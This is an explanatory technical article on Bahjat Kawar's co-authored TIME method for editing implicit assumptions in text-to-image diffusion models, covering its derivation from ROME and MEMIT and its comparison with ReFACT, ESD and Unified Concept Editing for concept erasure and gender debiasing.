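# Bahjat Kawar's TIME and its influence on concept editing and erasure in diffusion models

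## Text-to-image models, model editing and the origin of TIME

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, the prompt. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images from the web, and the models reproduce correlations in that data. For example, Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, generates red roses for the prompt "a pack of roses", although the prompt doesn't specify a color. A detail the model adds in this way is an implicit assumption. Many such assumptions are useful, but others are outdated or repeat a stereotype. Only 4% of the images that Stable Diffusion generates for "A photo of a CEO" contain female figures.

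TIME (Text-to-Image Model Editing) changes one implicit assumption in a trained model. *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) introduced the method with an example in which the edited model makes roses blue by default. The edit recalculates 2.2% of the diffusion model's weights (the numbers set during training) and takes about 0.4 seconds on one consumer graphics card. Later in 2023, a larger group extended TIME's equation into Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which makes many edits at once and can also erase an artist's style or suppress nudity.

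### From noise to image

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. During training, developers add noise to real images and adjust a network until it estimates that noise well. At each step of generation, the network estimates the noise in the current image, a fixed rule subtracts part of that estimate, and the slightly cleaner image goes into the next step. A schedule set in advance determines how much noise should remain at each step. Version 1.4, on which Orgad and colleagues tested TIME, takes 50 steps by default. The steps operate on a compressed form of the image, which a separate network expands at the end to 512 by 512 pixels.

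A model produces a different picture from each random starting point, or seed, even with the same prompt. A single image is therefore weak evidence of the model's assumptions, so researchers test an edit by counting outcomes over many seeds.

### How the prompt reaches the image

The prompt first goes through a text encoder, a network that splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. TIME relies on the fact that an embedding depends on the whole prompt as well as on its own token. For example, the embedding of "roses" in "a pack of blue roses" differs from the one in "a pack of roses" because it already contains some information about the color.

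The embeddings enter the picture through cross-attention, the layers in which the image being formed draws on the text. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 of them. Each holds a key matrix $W_K$ and a value matrix $W_V$, which turn every embedding $c$ into a key $k = W_K c$ and a value $v = W_V c$. Each location in the unfinished image has a vector of its own, the query, which the layer computes from the visual features there. With the queries, keys and values stacked as rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the layer computes

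$$M = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{m}}\right), \qquad O = MV,$$

where $m$ is the length of a key. The product $QK^\top$ scores how well each location matches each token, and the softmax function turns the scores at one location into positive shares that add up to one. The output $O$ is then an average of the values, weighted by those shares. Keys settle which token matters where, and values settle what it contributes. Where a flower is taking shape, the key for "roses" might score highly, and the value for "roses" then dominates what flows into that part of the image.

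Queries change at every step and with every seed, but keys and values depend only on the text, so a given prompt yields the same ones at all 50 steps of every image. An engineer can therefore edit the two matrices that produce them to change what a phrase contributes to every future image, without dealing with noise or pixels. Orgad and colleagues chose these matrices for this reason. *ReFACT* (2023), a method for updating facts such as who is president, instead alters one layer of the text encoder.

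The model also uses classifier-free guidance to make its images follow the prompt more closely. At each step, it predicts the noise with and without the prompt and amplifies the difference between the two predictions, by a default factor of 7.5 in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### Model editing before TIME

Retraining a large model to change one assumption is expensive, and fine-tuning it (training it further on a few examples) can damage its other abilities. Model editing instead aims to change a chosen piece of a trained model's knowledge by altering a few weights. The work that led to TIME began with *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, in which Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) edited a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of image generator. They changed the rule that a church-generating GAN used for the tops of towers, so that trees grew out of them in every church it drew afterwards.

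The method treats a layer as an associative memory, an idea that neural network researchers had explored since the 1970s. A matrix $W$ can store pairs of vectors, each a key $k$ and a value $v$, so that multiplying the key by the matrix approximately returns the value, $v \approx Wk$. If the keys are orthogonal and have length one, recall is exact when $W$ is the sum of the products $v_i k_i^\top$, because multiplying $W$ by one key makes every term except that key's own zero. Real keys overlap, so the best matrix is the one that minimizes the total squared error over all the pairs.

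Bau and colleagues asked how to overwrite a single pair, so that $k_*$ returns $v_*$, at the least cost to the others. The solution is

$$W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad C = KK^\top.$$

Here $W_0$ is the old matrix, the columns of $K$ are the stored keys, and $\Lambda$ is a vector chosen so that the new key returns the new value. $C$ measures how heavily the stored keys use each direction. Its inverse shifts the change toward directions those keys use little, so trees can replace tower tops without much harm to doors and windows. GAN layers contain further non-linear steps, so the equation gave only the direction of the change, and an optimization routine had to find $\Lambda$. One edit took about eight seconds. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) applied the approach to image classifiers.

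Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied this approach to language models. To find where a fact is stored, they first gave GPT-2 XL a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the embeddings of the subject so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought "Seattle" back. Across 1,000 facts, states in the middle layers at the last token of the subject had a strong effect. Restoring the feed-forward modules there, which process each token separately, raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention.

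The editing method that followed, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats one feed-forward matrix as the memory. The key stands for the subject and the value for what the model should produce about it. An optimization routine finds a value that makes "Paris" the likely answer, and the equation above then writes the pair into the matrix exactly, since no non-linear step is involved. This last operation is a closed-form edit, meaning that the new weights come from solving an equation once. ROME's keys and values are unrelated to those in attention, whereas TIME edits the key and value matrices of attention and treats each as a memory that is looked up with a text embedding.

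ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, removed that restriction with MEMIT, which drops the demand that the new pair be exact. Old and new pairs go into one sum of squared errors, and the best compromise changes the matrix by

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top \left(C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top\right)^{-1},$$

where $K_1$ holds the new keys, $R$ is the gap between the values the editor wants and those the old matrix returns, and $C_0$ sets how much the old memories count. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. After 10,000 edits to the language model GPT-J, it answered 96.7% of the edited questions correctly. ROME, applied to the same facts one after another, reached 21.0%, which is worse than the 26.4% of the model before any editing. TIME and UCE both use a least-squares compromise of this kind.

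Accumulated edits remain a problem for ROME's descendants in language models. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that r-ROME, a repaired version of ROME, resolves the collapse that a series of edits could cause, but that performance on other tasks still declines slowly as edits accumulate.

### Measuring an edit

The language-model work also supplied the metrics for evaluating edits. Suppose someone edits a model to output that Michael Jordan plays baseball. Efficacy is how often the edit works on the prompt used to make it. Generality is how often it carries over to related prompts, such as "What is Michael Jordan's sport?". Specificity is how often unrelated prompts keep their old answers, such as that Kobe Bryant plays basketball. Generality and specificity are hard to achieve together, because an edit strong enough to affect every paraphrase tends to change the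 answers to neighboring prompts too.

Applying the same measures to images requires a way to classify each image. Orgad and colleagues edited "A dog" into "A green dog" and then asked for puppies, which should turn green, and cats, which should not. They generated 24 images from different seeds for each test prompt. CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text, then assigned each image to either the plain description or the edited one. This method is easy to run and repeat, but CLIP must pick one of the two descriptions even when the image is garbled. CLIP is also closely related to Stable Diffusion's text encoder, so the evaluation is not fully independent of the model being tested.

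Two further metrics help detect general damage to the model. CLIP score measures how well generated images match their prompts, and FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures how much a set of generated images differs statistically from real photographs, so lower is better.

### The authors and their other work

David Bau and Yonatan Belinkov co-wrote ROME and MEMIT with Kevin Meng and others. In March 2023, each released a paper on altering the weights of image generators. Bau wrote *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023) with Rohit Gandikota and Joanna Materzyńska, who were equal first authors, and Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman. It presented ESD, which fine-tunes a model until it no longer produces a named style or object. The paper appeared on 13 March, and TIME followed on 14 March, too soon for either to have built on the other. Belinkov wrote TIME with Hadas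 Orgad and Bahjat Kawar, who were equal first authors; all three worked at the Technion in Israel. They described TIME as, to their knowledge, the first model editing technique for text-to-image models. That holds if editing excludes fine-tuning, since ESD had already changed such a model's weights.

In August, Gandikota, Materzyńska and Bau from ESD joined Orgad and Belinkov from TIME to publish *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (UCE; Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023). They name TIME as a direct inspiration. Kawar is not an author of UCE, ESD or ReFACT, so his contribution to concept erasure came through the equation he published with Orgad and Belinkov.

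Kawar's own field was image restoration. He did his doctorate at the Technion under Michael Elad from August 2020 to August 2023, according to the Technion's *Students Alumni* list for Elad's group. His thesis is listed in the Technion's *PhD and MSc Theses* register as "Diffusion Models in Image Restoration". In 2022 he was a first author of Denoising Diffusion Restoration Models (DDRM), which uses a pretrained diffusion model to repair degraded images. He interned that summer at Google Research in Tel Aviv. He was also an equal first author of Imagic, a method for editing a real photograph according to a text instruction. Unlike Imagic, which edits one image, TIME changes what the model generates for a phrase in every image. The TIME paper does not specify what each of its first authors contributed. Their publication records suggest that Belinkov brought the background in model editing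 and Kawar much of the experience with diffusion models, but that is a guess.

Some of TIME's funding came from organizations with an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy gave an AI Alignment grant, and the FTX Future Fund gave a grant through its regranting program. The Israel Science Foundation and others also contributed.

Kawar later worked as a computer vision researcher at Apple in Herzliya, according to his undated web page. Two papers indicate when he held this post. *Novel View Synthesis with Pixel-Space Diffusion Models* (Elata, Kawar and colleagues, 2024) generates a scene from a new viewpoint using a single photograph. *Accelerating Text-to-Video Generation with Calibrated Sparse Attention* (Yehezkel, Yadin and colleagues, 2026) speeds up video generation by up to 1.58 times, and still lists him at Apple in March 2026. Neither paper deals with editing or erasing concepts.

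Orgad and Kawar explained the purpose of TIME in a July 2024 Technion news article, *Correcting Biases and Updating Knowledge in Image Generation Models*. They said that models absorb assumptions from real-world data, and that some of these are useful. For example, because the model assumes the sky is blue, a short prompt is enough to produce a beautiful image. Other assumptions are wrong or biased, and they cited the 4% figure for women among generated CEOs. Retraining and fine-tuning are expensive and don't guarantee that a model will be free of unwanted assumptions, old or new. The researchers wanted "a precise method to control the assumptions that the model encodes". The article also describes UCE, ongoing research based on TIME in collaboration with Northeastern University and MIT, which extends the aim from correcting assumptions to removing offensive content and the styles of particular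 artists.

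## TIME's edit to the key and value matrices, and ReFACT's edit to the text encoder

TIME uses a source prompt that leaves a detail unspecified ("a pack of roses") and a destination prompt that adds it ("a pack of blue roses"). The unedited model can already generate blue roses from the destination prompt, so the edit needs no example images. It only has to change the key and value matrices so that the source prompt produces nearly the same keys and values as the destination prompt.

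### From two prompts to new weights

The text encoder turns both prompts into embeddings. TIME pairs the embedding $c_i$ of each source token with $c_i^*$, the embedding of the same token in the destination prompt. "Blue" has no counterpart in the source prompt, so TIME discards its embedding. The color still affects the edit because the destination embedding of "roses" contains information about it.

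Stable Diffusion's encoder computes each token's embedding from only that token and the ones before it, so "A", "pack" and "of" have identical embeddings in both prompts. The change comes from "roses" and the tokens after it, which are the end marker and the padding that fills the prompt up to 77 tokens.

The old matrices supply the targets, $k_i^* = W_K c_i^*$ and $v_i^* = W_V c_i^*$. For the value matrix, written $W$ here for short, TIME looks for the new matrix $W'$ that minimizes

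$$\sum_i \lVert W'c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W' - W \rVert_F^2 .$$

The sum measures how far the source tokens still are from their targets. The last term adds up the squared change in every single weight, and the positive number $\lambda$ sets how much that change costs. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\sum_i (W'c_i - v_i^*)\,c_i^\top + \lambda (W' - W) = 0,$$

and collecting the terms that contain $W'$ gives the solution

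$$W' = \Big(\lambda W + \sum_i v_i^* c_i^\top\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i c_i c_i^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

The inverse exists for any positive $\lambda$, so the best matrix is unique and can be computed without a training loop. The key matrix has the same solution with $k_i^*$ in place of $v_i^*$. Each of the 16 cross-attention layers has its own key and value matrices, and all 32 matrices can be solved for in parallel. Orgad and colleagues also include three rephrasings of each prompt pair in the sums ("A photo of ...", "An image of ..." and "A picture of ...") so that the edit depends less on one wording.

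A little algebra puts the solution in another form:

$$W' = W + \sum_i (v_i^* - Wc_i)\,c_i^\top \Big(\lambda I + \sum_i c_i c_i^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

This is MEMIT's update with $\lambda I$ in place of $C_0$. In MEMIT, $C_0$ records which directions the stored memories use heavily, and the update avoids those directions. TIME treats all directions alike, which leaves neighboring concepts less protected.

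### What λ trades off

A two-dimensional example makes the trade-off visible. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, let the source embedding be $c = (1, 0)$, and let its destination partner be $c^* = (1, 1)$, where the second coordinate stands for blueness. The target is then $v^* = (1, 1)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$,

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.91 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

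The source now gives $(1, 0.91)$, close to the target. But a neighboring concept, poppies, at $(0.8, 0.6)$ now gives $(0.8, 1.33)$, an unwanted shift of 0.73 toward blue. With $\lambda = 10$, the shifts are only 0.09 for the roses and 0.07 for the poppies, which leaves the poppies nearly unchanged but also leaves the roses red.

In both cases the neighbor moves 80% as far as the source. With a single source embedding, the output for any other embedding $x$ moves by

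$$\frac{c^\top x}{\lambda + \lVert c \rVert^2}\,(v^* - Wc),$$

so $\lambda$ turns the whole edit up or down, while the overlap $c^\top x$ determines how a neighbor fares relative to the source. Real prompts contribute many embeddings, and a large $\lambda$ then mostly suppresses changes along directions that few of them share, so the ratio can vary somewhat. Still, no value of $\lambda$ can separate two concepts whose embeddings nearly coincide.

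Orgad and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 100,000 on eight validation entries. Between 0.1 and 100, generality fell only from 67.8% to 62.5%. The formula explains this small change if the embeddings are long, since $\lambda$ has little effect until it is comparable with their squared lengths. At 100,000, generality was down to 33.1%, while specificity had risen only from 65.4% to 74.5%. Below 0.01, the solution becomes numerically unstable.

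TIME uses 0.1 by default, with the rephrasings and with both matrices edited, because that setting had the best harmonic mean of generality and specificity (66.6%). Editing only the value matrices gave 64.2%. A value of 0.01 without the rephrasings gave 66.3%, which is practically a tie on eight entries, so the default is reasonable but not clearly the best.

### Results on TIMED

The main test used TIMED (the Text-to-Image Model Editing Dataset), which Orgad and colleagues built. Each of its 147 entries combines one edit with five prompts that should change and five that should not, as with the green puppies and the ordinary cats. They tested 104 entries and excluded the other 43 because Stable Diffusion 1.4 couldn't reliably draw the result even when the prompt described it explicitly. CLIP matched fewer than 80% of those images to the intended description. The filter is fair, since TIME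 can only redirect a model to things it can already draw, but it means the scores come from favorable cases. TIME's success correlated at 0.73 with the unedited model's ability to draw the requested result.

The edit raised efficacy from 10.5% to 88.1% and generality from 12.3% to 69.0%. Specificity fell from 90.1% to 68.3%, so about 22 more of every 100 images of neighboring subjects wrongly took on the edited attribute. In one example, an edit that put cows on a beach could also put goats there.

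General image quality hardly changed. FID improved from 12.67 to 12.10, and CLIP score fell from 31.24 to 30.88. But both figures pool a few hundred images from each of the 104 edited models, so serious damage to a few models would barely affect either figure.

For comparison, Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the text encoder toward the same targets. This took 10 minutes per edit and often produced incoherent images. The best harmonic mean from fine-tuning on the validation entries was 52.1%, compared with 66.6% for TIME.

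### Gender bias and edits in bulk

TIME can also reduce gender stereotypes about professions. The goal is an even split between men and women, and a complete edit would reverse the bias, so Orgad and colleagues adjusted $\lambda$ to make a partial edit. For each of 35 professions, they used a source prompt such as "A CEO" and a destination prompt such as "A female CEO", which named the gender the model generated less often. They then searched for the $\lambda$ at which "A photo of a CEO" produced about half men and half women. The values ranged from 0.01 for housekeepers to 1,000,000 for clerks. They used CLIP to classify the people in the images as male or female, and acknowledged that this leaves out non-binary people.

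The TIME paper measures gender bias in a profession $p$ as $\Delta_p = |F_p - 50|/50$, where $F_p$ is the percentage of women in images generated from five test prompts, such as "A CEO laughing". A score of 0 means an even split and 1 means a single gender. TIME's edits reduced the average score from 0.57 to 0.28, while adding "male" or "female" to the prompt at random gave 0.14. Most of that 0.14 is due to chance, since each estimate rests on a few dozen images.

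Results varied widely around the average. Farmers went from 2.4% women to 49.6%, and housekeepers from 99.2% to 56.0%. CEOs reached 35.2%. Nurses barely moved, from 100% to 92%, and teachers overshot, from 84.8% to 35.2%. Some professions that had been close to balanced became less so, such as supervisors, who went from 47.2% women to 62.4%. Balancing is difficult partly because the split depends on the prompt's wording. In the unedited model, "A painting of a baker" gave 36% women and "a baker in the workplace" gave 76%, so a $\lambda$ tuned on one prompt can fail to balance others.

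The edited models still mostly followed prompts that specified a gender. After edits toward men, "a female [profession]" produced women in 99.7% of images, down from 100%. After edits toward women, prompts for men produced men in 88.4% of images, down from 94%. A model edited to balance "physician" generated only women for "a pregnant doctor", which a rule that inserts a random gender into every prompt would get wrong.

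When the team edited all 35 professions together with one shared $\lambda$, the average bias fell only to 0.48. The edits interfered with each other. For instance, making software developers more often female also made CEOs more often female. Professions with the same stereotype affected each other most.

Editing many ordinary assumptions at once caused a similar problem. The equation extends easily to bulk edits because its sums can run over the tokens of every edit. With 82 assumptions from TIMED and $\lambda$ raised to 1,000, efficacy was 89% and generality 75%, but specificity was only 47%. UCE was later designed in part to reduce this interference.

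### ReFACT's edit to the text encoder

TIME also can't edit a fact that links two phrases with no words in common, such as "The President of the United States" and "Joe Biden", because it has no matching tokens to pair. Dana Arad, Orgad and Belinkov designed *ReFACT* for facts of this kind. Their method leaves the diffusion model unchanged and edits one matrix in the text encoder, so the prompt's embeddings already encode the new fact when they reach cross-attention.

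ReFACT adapts ROME's rank-one edit and treats the second matrix of one feed-forward module in the text encoder as the memory. The key $k_*$ is the average input to that matrix at the subject's last token ("States"), taken over several prompts that mention the President of the United States.

ROME's way of finding the value didn't work well in this encoder, so the team devised a contrastive one. An optimization routine adjusts a vector $v$, which stands in for the module's output at that last token, to minimize

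$$\frac{\exp\, d\big(E_v(s), E(x_1)\big)}{\sum_{j} \exp\, d\big(E_v(s), E(x_j)\big)} .$$

Here $E_v(s)$ is the encoder's summary of the edit prompt with $v$ in place, taken at the end marker, and $d$ is the distance between two summaries. The target text $x_1$ is "Joe Biden". The other texts are contrastive examples, including the old answer, "Donald Trump", and unrelated captions such as "A cat". The fraction is small when the edit prompt is much closer to the target than to the other texts.

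The resulting vector $v_*$ then goes into the matrix $W$ through ROME's equation, which adds $\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$ to it. Here

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

ReFACT's edited matrix maps $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$, whereas TIME only approximates its targets. The team estimated $C$, which protects commonly used directions, from Wikipedia text. ReFACT changes 0.24% of the model's weights. The ReFACT paper reports 1.95% for TIME rather than 2.2%, presumably because it counts the text encoder in the total. ReFACT's last step is closed-form, like TIME's, but its search for $v_*$ takes up to two minutes per edit, which makes it much slower than TIME overall.

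ReFACT is weak at editing faces. When it added glasses to a celebrity, the whole face changed and the person was no longer recognizable. TIME preserved the features better. Editing a different layer of ReFACT's text encoder helped only slightly or not at all.

### Comparing the two methods

*ReFACT* compares the two methods on TIMED and on RoAD (the Roles and Appearances Dataset), a new set of 100 edits. Some edits give a role to a different person, and others replace one object with another, such as apples with avocados. ReFACT scored better on every editing measure. Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Pioneering Reliable Assessment in Text-to-Image Knowledge Editing*, repeated the comparison with a different test of success, and the order partly reversed on TIMED. Each cell below gives efficacy, generality and specificity in percent.

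| Dataset and source | Unedited model | TIME | ReFACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMED, *ReFACT* | 4.3 / 6.2 / 95.7 | 83.2 / 64.1 / 76.0 | 98.2 / 88.0 / 79.2 |
| TIMED, Gu and colleagues | 25.8 / 50.9 / 95.2 | 84.5 / 79.1 / 82.0 | 65.4 / 70.9 / 86.3 |
| RoAD, *ReFACT* | 1.2 / 3.8 / 99.4 | 52.2 / 42.7 / 75.4 | 93.4 / 86.8 / 95.4 |
| RoAD, Gu and colleagues | 2.9 / 14.1 / 96.0 | 28.8 / 37.4 / 82.6 | 39.1 / 53.5 / 88.9 |

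TIME's specificity on TIMED is 76.0% in the first row but 68.3% in its own paper. A likely reason is that the TIME team classified images with a small version of CLIP (ViT-B/32) and the ReFACT team used a much larger one (ViT-G/14). Only figures from the same study are safe to compare.

The RoAD rows also test TIME on a task it was not designed for, so Arad, Orgad and Belinkov had to adapt it. For roles, they wrote destination prompts that repeat the source, such as "Joe Biden as the President of the United States". No such phrasing exists for an edit from apples to avocados, so for that they edited only the padding tokens. Some of the edited models produced incoherent images, and FID rose from 12.67 to 17.56.

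The ReFACT paper also tested two other versions of TIME that resembled ReFACT more closely by editing only the end marker. These did worse, and the paper concluded that the gap between the methods comes from the part of the model each one edits. That doesn't quite follow, because neither version gave TIME an optimized target vector or a record of commonly used directions like $C$, and either could also explain ReFACT's advantage.

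TIME and ReFACT both used CLIP to judge whether an image better matched the old or the new description, so a face that resembles neither Trump nor Biden can pass. Gu and colleagues instead generated 50 images of the target with the unedited model and scored how well they matched the target description. An image from the edited model counts as a success only if its score is no more than two standard deviations below the average of those 50. On ReFACT's edits of roles, this threshold agreed better with the judgments of a vision-language model and of human annotators than the choice between descriptions did.

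That check covered only faces, however, and the threshold seems lenient for TIMED. The unedited model already passes half of the generality prompts, probably because a picture of an ordinary dog matches "a green dog" fairly well. The raw scores therefore overstate what either edit achieved. TIME still leads when both are compared with the unedited model, with a gain of 28 points in generality to ReFACT's 20.

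In *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), Xiong, Wu and colleagues also evaluated ReFACT with an either-or test and measured generality of 81.8% on TIMED and 86.4% on RoAD, close to the original results. ReFACT's lower scores in the stricter study are therefore probably due to how that study measured success, not to a faulty reimplementation. Together, the tests support using TIME to change an attribute such as a color and ReFACT to change who or what a phrase refers to, though ReFACT often produces only a partial likeness.

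TIME does worst on edits to facts. Gu and colleagues built a harder dataset of role changes, CAKE, which includes paraphrases and prompts that involve two edited facts at once. On CAKE, TIME's efficacy was 3.5% and ReFACT's was 33.7%. When they applied ten or more edits together, TIME could no longer make any of them and often produced pure noise.

Evidence on how many edits ReFACT can handle is mixed. Its developers applied 90 edits in sequence with only a slight loss in performance, but Xiong and colleagues found that performance was hard to maintain beyond 30. On RoAD, Gu and colleagues saw its overall score fall from 57.1% to 36.8% when they made all the edits at once.

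Their own alternative leaves the weights unchanged. A language model checks each prompt for an outdated phrase and rewrites it before it reaches the image generator. On TIMED this reached 97.0% efficacy and 91.6% generality, well above both editing methods, although its specificity was lower than either's, at 72.7%. Prompt rewriting suits a company that runs the model on its own servers, but someone who downloads the weights can leave the rewriting step out, whereas an edit to the weights comes with the model.

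### Edits in newer image generators

The location of an edit also affects whether it works on newer models. TIME edits matrices in the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1. *GEM* (2026), a study of concept erasure, notes that modern diffusion transformers, the architecture behind Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, no longer have these layers. The study couldn't apply UCE, which edits the same matrices as TIME, to Stable Diffusion 3, partly because this model combines the embeddings of two different text encoders before the projection layers.

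FLUX still uses a CLIP text encoder alongside a second one, so edits like ReFACT's could apply to it. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) introduced HiRM, which erases a concept by modifying only the CLIP encoder. Its developers put the modified encoder into FLUX without further training, and it suppressed the concept about as well as methods fine-tuned on FLUX. Another CLIP edit, Diff-Q, had only a limited effect when they transferred it the same way.

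## Unified Concept Editing: many edits at once, for erasing and debiasing

TIME's edits interfered with one another when many were made at once, and each could only make a phrase more specific. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) lets the user list concepts that must stay the same, and it can map a phrase to something unrelated or to nothing. This remapping lets UCE erase concepts, a task its developers adopted from ESD.

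### ESD: training a model away from a concept

ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) turns classifier-free guidance around. Gandikota and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the model so that the concept's name pushes its noise prediction away from the concept instead of toward it. With $\epsilon^*$ for the frozen original, $\epsilon$ for the copy, $x_t$ for the noisy image at step $t$ and $c$ for the name, the training target is

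$$\epsilon(x_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon^*(x_t, t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon^*(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon^*(x_t, t)\big].$$

The bracketed term is the change that the name makes to the prediction, and $\eta$, usually 1, sets how strongly the target shifts in the opposite direction. Training needs no photographs or artworks because the copy generates a partly denoised image of the concept. The original model predicts the noise in that image with and without the name, and a small update to the copy's weights brings its prediction closer to the target. These steps repeat 1,000 times.

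The layers that ESD trains determine what it erases. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, so it acts mainly when the prompt names the concept, which suits erasing an artist's style. ESD-u trains all the other layers of the denoising network. These layers help draw a car whether or not the prompt contains the word "car", so ESD-u suits erasing nudity, which often appears in images whose prompts never mention it. One passage of the UCE paper wrongly describes ESD-u as training only cross-attention, but a later passage describes it correctly.

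In a small study, 13 people rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that an image came from the same artist as five real works. Imitations by the unedited model averaged 3.21, and images from ESD-x averaged 1.12. Objects were harder to erase than styles. When ESD-u was used to erase "church", the model often dropped the crosses but kept the building.

### From a general penalty to a list of protected concepts

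UCE replaces TIME's general penalty, $\lambda\lVert W'-W\rVert_F^2$, with a sum over a preservation set $P$ of named concepts. If $E$ is the set of concepts to edit, the new matrix minimizes

$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W'c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W'c_j - Wc_j \rVert^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero, as for TIME, gives

$$W' = \Big(\sum_{E} v_i^* c_i^\top + \sum_{P} W c_j c_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^\top + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

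TIME is the special case of UCE where the coordinate directions $e_1, e_2, \dots$ of the embedding space, each weighted by $\lambda$, take the place of real concepts in $P$. The products $e_j e_j^\top$ add up to the identity matrix, so the two sums over $P$ become TIME's terms $\lambda W$ and $\lambda I$. Written as a change to the old matrix, UCE's solution is also MEMIT's update with $C_0 = \sum_P c_j c_j^\top$. MEMIT estimates $C_0$ from a large sample of text, whereas UCE's user chooses the concepts that go into it.

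The inverse exists only if the listed embeddings span the whole space, which has 768 dimensions in Stable Diffusion 1.4. A short list can't span it, so Gandikota and colleagues add the coordinate directions back in. In practice, UCE combines a list of protected concepts with a general penalty like TIME's.

The two-number example shows what the list can and can't do. Roses at $(1, 0)$ should move to $(1, 1)$, and TIME's edit dragged poppies at $(0.8, 0.6)$ along with them. Put poppies on the list, leave out the general penalty, and both demands can be met exactly:

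$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & -0.33 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Roses now give $(1, 1)$ and poppies stay at $(0.8, 0.6)$. But the sky, an unlisted third concept at $(0, 1)$, goes to $(0, -0.33)$ and loses all its blueness. TIME's edit had left the sky alone because the embeddings of sky and roses don't overlap. With the general penalty back at $\lambda = 0.1$, roses reach only 0.81 on the blue coordinate, poppies shift by 0.14 and the sky still drops to 0.16. A real embedding space has far more than two dimensions, so a short list does less damage there, but the edit still protects only the listed concepts and those close to them.

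### Three kinds of target

UCE uses the same equation for every type of edit and changes only the target $v_i^*$. When a concept's name has several tokens, UCE matches its last token to the last token of the replacement.

To erase a style, Unified Concept Editing sets the target to the old output for a more general concept, $v_i^* = Wc_*$. "Kelly McKernan", an artist who sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion in 2023, then produces the output that "art" used to produce. To moderate unsafe content, the method sets the target to the old output for an empty prompt, so "nudity" contributes no more than an empty prompt would.

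Debiasing keeps the concept and adds attributes to it:

$$v_i^* = W\,[\,c_i + \alpha_1 a_1 + \dots + \alpha_p a_p\,].$$

The $a$'s are embeddings of words such as "male" and "female", and the $\alpha$'s set how much of each to add. Unlike TIME's method, this one works with more than two attributes. The right amounts vary by profession, so a loop finds them. In each round, the current model generates test images for every profession still on the edit list, and CLIP estimates the share of each attribute. A profession within five percentage points of its goal moves to the preservation set, which should shield it from later edits. The others are edited in proportion to their remaining gap. (The published pseudocode subtracts the goal from the current share, which would move the share in the wrong direction unless the step size is negative.) The loop ends when the edit list is empty.

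### What UCE achieved in its developers' tests

Across about three dozen professions, the unedited model deviated from an even gender split by an average of 0.67, on the same 0-to-1 scale that TIME used. TIME reduced the deviation to 0.44, TIME with a preservation term to 0.31, and UCE to 0.22. More than half of UCE's advantage over TIME thus came from protecting the other professions, and the rest from the loop.

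Some professions moved much closer to balance. The deviation for carpenters, for example, fell from 0.92 to 0.06. Others that had been nearly balanced got worse, such as counselors, whose deviation rose from 0.06 to 0.40, a 70–30 split. Under the loop's rule, a profession starting at 0.06 should have joined the preservation set almost immediately, so later edits probably moved it anyway. The loop's stopping rule corresponds to a deviation of at most 0.10, but the final average was twice that.

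For race, the team showed sample images but gave no figures, because they considered automatic classification of race too unreliable. They also found that attributes have biases of their own. The prompt "a black person" produced 48% men and "a native american person" 96%, so balancing race in this way can skew gender.

The object test covered ten classes, such as golf balls and French horns, with no preservation set. After UCE erased a class, an image classifier recognized it in 2.6% of the images on average, compared with 12.6% after ESD-u and 78.2% before any edit. For churches, the figure was 8.4% after UCE and 54.2% after ESD-u. Accuracy on the other nine classes was 79.8% with UCE and 63.2% with ESD-u. The comparison favors UCE because the test prompts name the object, and editing how the model processes a name works best on such prompts.

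UCE was, however, less effective than ESD-u at erasing nudity. On 4,703 prompts from I2P, a benchmark of prompts that tend to yield inappropriate images, UCE cut explicit imagery by 49% and ESD-u by 64%. Many of these prompts don't mention nudity, so redirecting the word misses them. The ESD paper's counts for the same prompts fell from 796 images to 134, an 83% cut, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages. UCE changed ordinary images less. Compared with the original model's output, its images scored 0.12 on LPIPS, which measures how different two images look, and those of ESD-u scored 0.23.

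A single model edited to erase styles, debias professions and moderate nudity did about as well as models edited for each task separately. Its gender deviation was 0.27, and it cut explicit imagery by 58%.

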